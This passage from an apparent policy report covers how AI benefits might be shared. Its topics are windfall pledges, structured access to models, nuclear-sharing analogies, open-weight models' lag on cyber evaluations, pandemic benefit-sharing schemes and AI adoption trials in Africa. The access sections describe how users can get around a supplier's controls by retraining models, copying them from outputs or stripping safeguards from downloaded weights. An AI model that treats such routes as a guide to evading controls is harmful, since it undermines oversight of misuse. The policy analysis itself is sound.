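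OpenAI's experience is mixed evidence on whether an early promise can bind a successful firm. OpenAI replaced its promise before any windfall arrived, when the cap had become an obstacle to raising money. But it could not simply drop the promise, because its nonprofit had legal claims that state officials could defend, and the nonprofit ended up with shares worth about $130 billion. The distributor of a Windfall Clause would be more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit and could refuse to change the terms, but it might still accept a smaller, certain sum if it doubted it would win in court.

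At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025 per cent of its holdings. Under Alaska's rule, which allows spending of up to 5 per cent a year, it could give away more than $8 billion annually.

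The foundation plans to give much more. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion that had no deadline, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The grants are meant to support health research and help society cope with AI's effects on jobs, mental health and security. The foundation's record gives some reason for caution. The nonprofit's yearly spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into the new company, and it gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024.

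Most of this wealth is in OpenAI shares. The foundation has to sell them or wait for dividends before it can spend the money, and a fall in OpenAI's value would leave it with less. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* also quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, who asks whether the OpenAI Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Because the foundation owns the shares, no one has to make the company hand over the money, but the foundation's directors can still decide to spend it slowly.

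### Who has signed

No AI company has publicly announced signing a Windfall Clause. Bridge planned to examine the clause in seven countries' legal systems, but he set the project aside in 2023 because of other research. The Windfall Trust shares its name with one of the three distribution schemes in the 2020 report, but it is a nonprofit that studies and promotes policies for sharing the gains from AI, not a fund with windfall money to distribute.

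Companies and founders have made smaller promises in advance. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would devote about 1 per cent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. Technology entrepreneurs sign binding commitments with the charity Founders Pledge to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Both amounts are modest compared with what the giver keeps, and Google's came due within a year, leaving its managers little time to change their minds.

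## Can access be shared without spreading dangerous capabilities?

A company can share access to its models without waiting for a windfall. But a model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a thief. The company can stop the thief only if it keeps some control over the model, and that control also lets it cut off the hospital.

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants AI to advise rural clinics in Chichewa. If the ministry gets a finished chatbot, the supplier decides which questions it will answer. A monitored interface would let the ministry's programmers build their own application, and the supplier would see every request. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) could teach the model local drug names. Dedicated compute would let the ministry run a model of its choice, and the supplier would know how many chips it used but perhaps not what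 for. If the ministry had a model's weights, the clinics could work offline, but the supplier could do nothing if someone misused the copy.

| Form of access | Benefit to a recipient with skilled staff | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Risk of dangerous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished service | Lowest: the features are fixed | Yes, at once | Lowest |
| Monitored interface | Moderate: the recipient builds its own applications | Yes, at once, but users keep the outputs | Low to moderate |
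| Supervised fine-tuning | Fairly high: the model learns local languages and tasks | Yes, while the adapted model stays on the supplier's computers | Moderate: further training can weaken safeguards |
| Dedicated compute | High: the recipient can run or train other models | Yes if rented, no if the recipient owns the chips | Moderate to high, depending on its size |
| Model weights | Highest, if the recipient has computers to run them | No | Highest |

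The ranking assumes that the model is equally capable in every row. A chatbot built on an excellent model may help a clinic more than the weights of a poor one, and a ministry without engineers would benefit most from the kind of access in the first row. The supplier loses control when the recipient no longer depends on it, but that independence does not always bring the recipient the greatest benefit.

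### Use without a copy

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, coined the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a model without possessing it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares them to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

He argues that publishing only part of a model does not work. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Publishing more or less of the model would not have limited them to harmless uses.

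Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use a model and for what. A company that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls, for instance by retraining the model or building a copy without the restrictions.

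Both are much easier to apply when the model stays on the company's computers. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020. It sorted proposed uses into those it considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge individually. It could also watch for violations, block users and change the rules later. Engineers can also protect a model on the user's own machine, for example by making it work only with a secret key, but Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle.

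A cloud service can still give customers a good deal of independence. The company could fine-tune a model on a customer's data after checking the request. It could also run researchers' tools for studying the model's inner workings and return the results. But the company can't fully withdraw access to the model's capabilities, because a customer can train a new model on the answers it has already received. Companies limit the number of questions customers can ask partly for this reason.

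One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and a shared platform could apply them for laboratories too small to run a platform of their own. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power, because people who download it gain the freedom to use it as they like but no say over how others use it.

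Weights would give the Malawian ministry no vote on what AI companies do, as he says, but a cloud customer has no vote either until somebody creates the wider institutions he describes. In the meantime, the customer also lacks the freedom that weights would give. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends structured access for academics and raises the question of how to keep it from entrenching existing inequalities among researchers. A company can check a Stanford professor's identity and employer in minutes, but a self-taught programmer in Lilongwe may have no credentials that the company recognises.

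### Bostrom on openness

Before the term "structured access" existed, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined what would happen if developers promptly released their code and published their methods. Bostrom expected mostly good results in the short run. Copying software costs almost nothing, so more people could use it, provided they had the hardware and skills.

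He worried about the final stages of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in data and computing power, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is done. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one.

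Openness would also make it harder for a small group to keep the gains for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, saying that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom finds the prospect attractive but notes that it gives more people access to advanced technology. If some future weapon is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, each additional owner makes it more likely that someone will use it.

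He therefore treats different kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety methods seems clearly good to him, and being open about a project's goals generally does too. Openness about code and science is good early in AI development but may be dangerous near the end. A developer could start open and close later, but then its early openness wouldn't guarantee that it would share advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-3 on its own computers five years after Musk's remark.

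### The nuclear bargain

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US government, found that atomic weapons and atomic energy depended on the same industry and technology. It proposed that an international authority take charge of the dangerous activities.

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June. The authority would control uranium and the plants that could make material for bombs, license safer activities and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

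In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that suppliers share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology with individual countries, instead of putting the technology under common ownership. The United States and others provided research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. The IAEA followed in 1957.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while countries that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Article IV affirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. That right can cover enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium, both of which can also produce material for bombs. Critics call the article a giant loophole because a member can come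 close to building a weapon while claiming to exercise its rights.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada had given India a research reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, both for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor, the plutonium and its trained scientists.

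Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the customer had built itself, and the group adopted the same requirement in 1992. The United States also asked some countries to give up part of what Article IV allows. Cleary writes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that US agreements with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan barred them from making nuclear fuel.

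The IAEA's fuel bank, a model for the proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. It has room for 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for about three years. A country that buys from it must accept IAEA inspections but does not have to give up enriching uranium.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another civilian nuclear help. Using statistical tests, he found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced threats to their security. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the chance. He supported the statistics with brief histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concluded that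 no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

Gartzke and Kroenig report that Brown and Kaplow later found a similar effect, with the IAEA's own technical cooperation increasing the probability of proliferation.

It is harder to show that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a companion study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann also found that suppliers chose their customers mainly for strategic reasons, with little evidence that worries about proliferation guided them. If they favoured friends with dangerous neighbours, they were helping the countries with the most reason to want a bomb.

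The study led to a published exchange, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010). Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) later challenged it at greater length, looking at countries that built power reactors. Miller counted 28 countries that had a nuclear energy programme at some point and never pursued a bomb between 1945 and 2009.

Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Seven of them had no energy programme at the time. Of the other ten, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had begun an energy programme before their weapons programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running by then. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb. In his statistical tests, Miller found that countries with energy programmes were not significantly more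 likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to succeed once they had a weapons programme.

The figure of 28 makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is. Seven of those countries inherited their reactors when a larger state broke up, and four never finished building theirs. That leaves 17 that built and ran reactors without seeking a bomb, which is still more than three times the number that began with nuclear energy and moved on to weapons.

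Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that they also make it politically harder in two ways. First, energy programmes import equipment, employ known scientists and accept inspections, so intelligence agencies know where to look. North Korea began building a reactor in secret, and the United States noticed only two years later. Second, an energy programme makes sanctions more painful. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country caught seeking a bomb could lose its fuel and much of its electricity.

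The two studies measure different things, so they could both be right. Fuhrmann counts help such as the Canadian reactor that supplied India's plutonium, which Miller's measure leaves out because the reactor generated no electricity. A few trained scientists and a small reactor give a country skills without making it dependent on anyone, while a network of power stations ties it to foreign suppliers for decades. Miller also credits the restraints to officials who feared proliferation and worked to prevent it, so his results give little support to sharing without safeguards.

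### Where the comparison fails

Cloud access resembles imported reactor fuel because the country needs a continuing supply, which the supplier can stop. But once a country has downloaded a model's weights, it can run the model for as long as it has chips and electricity, so the threat of sanctions largely disappears.

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a country has enriched it. Most reactors use fuel containing less than 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, whereas weapons usually need about 90 per cent. AI has no similar gap between civilian and military grades. A model that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. Copying a model takes hours and leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing, although a large training run needs a data centre that they could find.

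Nuclear rules also apply to states, because very few other organisations could build a bomb, but a criminal gang can run an open model on rented computers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group included nearly every country that sold reactors or fuel. AI has no equivalent group, so if American companies withhold a model, a Chinese company may publish one nearly as good.

Nuclear history therefore supports sharing AI through means such as services and rented compute, which let the supplier see what recipients are doing and keep recipients dependent on it. Poorer countries have good reason to dislike being monitored and dependent, and open models offer them a way to avoid both.

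### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its estimate of three months the previous October. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

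The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One part of the test had 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically educated beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

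AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one involves 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best available when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was probably longer than the headline figure of four to seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the networks had no defenders.

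Estimates differ on whether the gap is growing. AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its account the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's general index shows it widening slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills, based on the newer GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case Epoch AI's four months could be nearer to eight.

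When the leading models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

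Open models are also cheaper to use. One full attempt at AISI's network test cost about $85 with either of the closed models compared, but $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, also open. Lower prices help a university in Dhaka, but they also help criminals. AISI found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of the open models, and anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards altogether.

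### Who received the strongest models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. The partners it named included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, all based in the United States. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. OpenAI similarly reserved GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work, for vetted defenders.

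Britain could examine both companies' models through AISI, and the United States had CAISI. Other governments had to ask for access. In June, financial regulators were seeking more information about the most advanced systems, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

People outside these organisations still benefit from their repairs. If the Linux Foundation's engineers fix a flaw, a hospital in Nairobi that installs the update is safer without using the model. But nobody in California is likely to check the software that Kenya's government wrote for its tax office. A Kenyan team would need access to do that, perhaps under supervision at one of the centres in the UN's capacity network. Choosing recipients by how many people use their software makes sense for defence, but it puts large American companies first.

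### Are a few months worth having?

Some people think withholding models is pointless because open models soon catch up. They argue that criminals need only wait, while honest users lose months of benefit. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

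Others think the first months are decisive. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both men's views and adds that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models does not yet cover open ones.

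Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. The table uses invented rates and assumes that a new closed model reveals a set of flaws, and that organisations each month repair a fixed share of those remaining.

| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Left after four months | Left after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 6% | Under 1% |

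A four-month delay removes most of the danger in the bottom row but less than a fifth of it in the top row, where the critics of withholding are nearly right. Apple may well belong in the bottom row and a district hospital with one technician in the top row, so the same delay could protect rich users and do little for poor ones.

Data on actual repair rates, broken down by country and type of organisation, would therefore help settle the argument more than another measurement of the lag. Researchers could also compare the number of attacks before and after an open model reaches a given level of skill. A sharp rise after its release would suggest that withholding similar models had limited attacks. If the number didn't change, either attackers already had what they needed or the model was less useful to them than expected from its test results. Researchers could soon make this comparison.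 If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured also applied to the models of April 2026, open equivalents would appear between August and November.

The answer for cyber attacks may not apply to biology. Engineers can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every user within days. The fastest vaccine effort in history, against Covid-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorised doses of a fully tested vaccine. That is longer than any of these estimates of the lag.

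## Does sharing reach the people it is meant for?

Most people in the poorest countries waited much longer for a Covid-19 vaccine than people in rich countries did. A sharing scheme can fail because whoever holds the good sends too little of it or sends it too late, which is a failure of supply. It can also fail because the recipients lack the staff, electricity or skills to use what arrives, which is a failure of absorptive capacity. The problem is supply if one more delivery would help people at once, and capacity if it would sit in a warehouse.

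### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters should belong to everyone. Lumps of rock there contain nickel, cobalt and manganese, and many people expected companies to start collecting them soon. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared the minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to license miners and share the proceeds.

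A company had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one and reserve the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, licensed companies had to sell the Enterprise their own on fair commercial terms.

The United States refused to sign, partly because of this compulsory transfer, and almost no industrial country ratified the convention. A 1994 agreement removed most of their objections. It cancelled the compulsory transfer, so the Enterprise would have to buy technology at market prices or find a partner. It also ended member states' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine and dropped the detailed schedule of payments miners would owe.

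By the end of 2025, the Authority had granted about 30 exploration contracts, but no company had begun commercial mining under them. Forty-three years after the promise, there were no royalties to share, and governments had not agreed on a royalty rate. Some of the reserved sites had gone to a Canadian company's subsidiaries, which Nauru and Tonga sponsored. Those countries may earn something, but most of the profit would probably go to foreign investors. So far, the benefit has been training, which companies must provide for people from developing countries during exploration.

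### The Nagoya Protocol

A drug company could once collect a plant in a poor country, patent a medicine based on it and owe that country nothing. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which took effect in 2014, the company needs the country's consent and a contract on sharing the benefits. The benefits may be a percentage of sales, joint research or training. The company's home country, if it has joined, promises to check that the company complied. More than 140 parties have joined, but the United States has not.

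By late 2025 governments had issued about 6,300 certificates confirming that a user had permission. India had issued more than half of them, and about three-quarters of the parties had issued none. Part of the shortfall comes from a lack of capacity, because a country needs lawyers, scientists and a working permit office to negotiate benefit-sharing contracts. A certificate also doesn't guarantee any money, because most research never leads to a product.

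Payment comes sooner when the product is already on sale. Under a 2019 agreement, South Africa's rooibos tea industry pays the Khoi and San, whose traditional knowledge it used, 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or roughly $700,000.

The protocol has a large gap, because once scientists publish a plant's genetic sequence online, a company may be able to make the useful molecule without obtaining the plant. Governments responded with the Cali Fund, which asks companies that profit from such data to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. Contributions are voluntary, and the fund had no money when it opened in February 2025.

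### Pandemic influenza

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would probably never get. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, so Indonesia could bargain.

The result was WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. The framework is not a treaty, but a vaccine maker that wants virus samples from WHO's laboratory network has to sign a binding contract. The company chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserving that much at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half the network's running costs when the framework began.

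These payments came to more than $200 million in the first decade and have helped poorer countries detect and plan for outbreaks. WHO has estimated that the contracts would secure more than 400 million vaccine doses in a pandemic. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, before the contracts existed, WHO relied on donations and delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the doses, or whether the governments of the countries where they make them would allow exports.

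### COVAX

Gavi, WHO and the research funder CEPI set up COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the world. Donors would pay for the doses sent to 92 poorer economies, and each participating country would initially get enough for up to 20 per cent of its people. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

Rich countries signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for several times as many doses as they needed, before COVAX had the money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India in early 2021, the government restricted vaccine exports for most of the year. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in mid-January 2022, so it missed its 2021 target by more than half. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

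Some countries struggled to use even the few doses they received. In April 2021 the Democratic Republic of Congo gave back 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses because it could not use them before they expired. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said that in December poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because they were too close to expiring. Donors helped to cause what looks like a failure of capacity by giving away vaccines with only weeks left.

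By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses. In the 92 poorer economies, 57 per cent of people had completed their first course of vaccination, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. The vaccines reached most of the people they were meant for, but many got them after the most dangerous period.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members tried to correct this with the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to supply WHO with 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they produced them in a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production and sell WHO the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. Manufacturers produced about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had supplied 20 per cent, WHO would have had about 2.2 billion doses,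 more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until members finish an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. They missed their original deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models under discussion in July, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both rely on binding contracts, but they differ on where laboratories should keep samples and data and on when a user's duty to share benefits begins. Members also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to build on in talks with each manufacturer. More than 80 states had proposed draft contracts by December 2025.

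The same dispute over genetic sequences weakened the Nagoya Protocol. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. This would let researchers start work without paperwork, but WHO would not know which companies had used a sequence and owed something in return.

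A ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The countries recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Three more rounds will take place in January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

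### Leverage and timing

| Scheme | Who held the scarce good | Was payment binding? | When it fell due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | States and companies with mining technology | Yes in 1982, but much weaker after 1994 | Once mining began | Training, but no mining royalties |
| Nagoya Protocol | Countries held the samples, and companies held the products | Only under a signed contract | Usually when a product sold | Modest sums, and few countries active |
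| Influenza framework | Countries held the viruses, and companies held the vaccines | Yes, by contract | Cash every year, doses in a pandemic | Cash arrives, doses untested |
| COVAX | Vaccine makers and rich states | Purchases yes, donations no | During the emergency | Less than half the target on time |
| Pandemic Agreement | As for influenza | Intended, but the terms are unsettled | During an emergency | Not in force |

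The influenza payments have been the most reliable because poorer countries could withhold something vaccine makers needed, and because the companies owed the money every year, whether or not they profited from a pandemic. The 1982 seabed rules were also formally binding, but the states with the technology could refuse to join. Those states won concessions before anyone had earned anything from the minerals, much as OpenAI replaced its profit cap before any windfall arrived.

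The Windfall Clause's large payments, like those of the seabed regime, depend on a distant event. Its small payments at lower profits are closer to the influenza contributions, which is a good reason to make them bigger and start them sooner. The proposed UN fund for AI would depend on donors' goodwill, as COVAX did, and so carries the same risk.

Poorer countries have less to bargain with in AI than Indonesia had in 2007, because companies have already copied much of what they want from the internet. But companies still need new data, such as recordings of languages that few people write. A group of countries could offer recordings in return for a yearly payment and reserved computing power. They would have to keep the recordings out of public databases, so local developers couldn't use them either unless the countries arranged separate access.

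### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines 2025 figures from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) with early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The latest figures are from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

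| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between them barely changed, because use grew by about 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South, which started from a lower level.

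Income explains much of the difference in AI use between countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. There are exceptions. In early 2026, AI use was slightly lower in the United States (31.3 per cent) than in Hungary (32.2 per cent), according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so they are probably less certain where most people go online by phone. A person who asked one question in three months also counts the same as someone who uses AI all day.

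Averages can hide large differences within a country. The World Bank found that Nigeria's formal businesses used AI about as much as American ones, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026). But more than nine in ten Nigerian workers work informally, for example as market traders or small-scale farmers, so this finding covers only a small part of the workforce.

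### Business advice in Kenya

People who use AI do not necessarily benefit from it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Kenya that measured whether an AI business adviser helped small businesses. The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements and gave half of them free, unlimited use of the adviser on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, which the researchers had spent four months adapting. If an owner asked how to raise money, for instance, it would suggest an informal savings group instead of venture capital.

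The other half received business guides written for small firms in developing countries, so the researchers could compare AI with the help such owners usually get. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profits into one index, and surveyed the owners four times over the two months after the adviser became available. Ninety-seven per cent completed every survey.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. But the effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later published version, reports that the adviser caused owners whose businesses had been doing badly to do nearly 10 per cent worse,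 while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. If those percentages applied to profits, a business earning $20 a month would fall to about $18, and one earning $200 would rise to about $230.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Struggling owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more, which can lose money if customers do not respond. Successful owners picked changes that suited their businesses, such as backup power for blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

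This was a failure of absorptive capacity among people who already had phones and internet access. The typical participant was 26 years old and held a college degree, so the trial provides little evidence about the least educated Kenyans. Eighty per cent had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. With more time, they might have learned to judge its advice better. A newer model might also give fewer generic answers, but it would still need enough information about the business to identify which suggestions a struggling owner should ignore.

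### Tutoring in Nigeria

A World Bank trial in Benin City gave students supervision and structured lessons as well as access to a chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an after-school English programme at nine public schools in June and July 2024. Students, typically 15 years old, attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in computer labs, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that also ran on GPT-4. Teachers with three days' training supervised them. Each session followed the national curriculum and began with a prompt that instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of just giving answers.

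The researchers used a lottery to assign 657 interested students to the programme and 671 to a control group. English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The students also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their regular end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme did. A review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries found a median effect on reading of 0.14 standard deviations.

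The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of 18 hours of supervised study. In addition, 36 per cent of the students in the programme and 50 per cent of the control group missed the final test. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this. But when they left out one large school, the effect on the overall test, which also covered digital skills and AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations and was only weakly significant.

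Their estimate for a full school year is much less reliable. They multiplied the gain per session to predict an improvement of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on attendance. That assumes the 72nd session would help as much as the 12th, and few educational programmes stay that effective for that long.

Students at all levels gained, but richer students and those with better grades gained more. For many of the poorer students, these sessions were among their first experiences with a computer. Power cuts and lost connections interrupted the lessons, even though the researchers had chosen schools with the computer labs that the lessons required.

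### Other trials

Two other tutoring trials suggest that the design of an AI tutor matters more than whether students have one. De Simone and colleagues report that students in Ghana who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week improved much more than students without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. In Türkiye, high-school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later took a test without it and did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had access to it. They had apparently let the chatbot do the work. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

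*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), a newer trial, tested AI with professionals across nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had an assistant based on GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than colleagues without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they felt better. OpenAI staff helped to write the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

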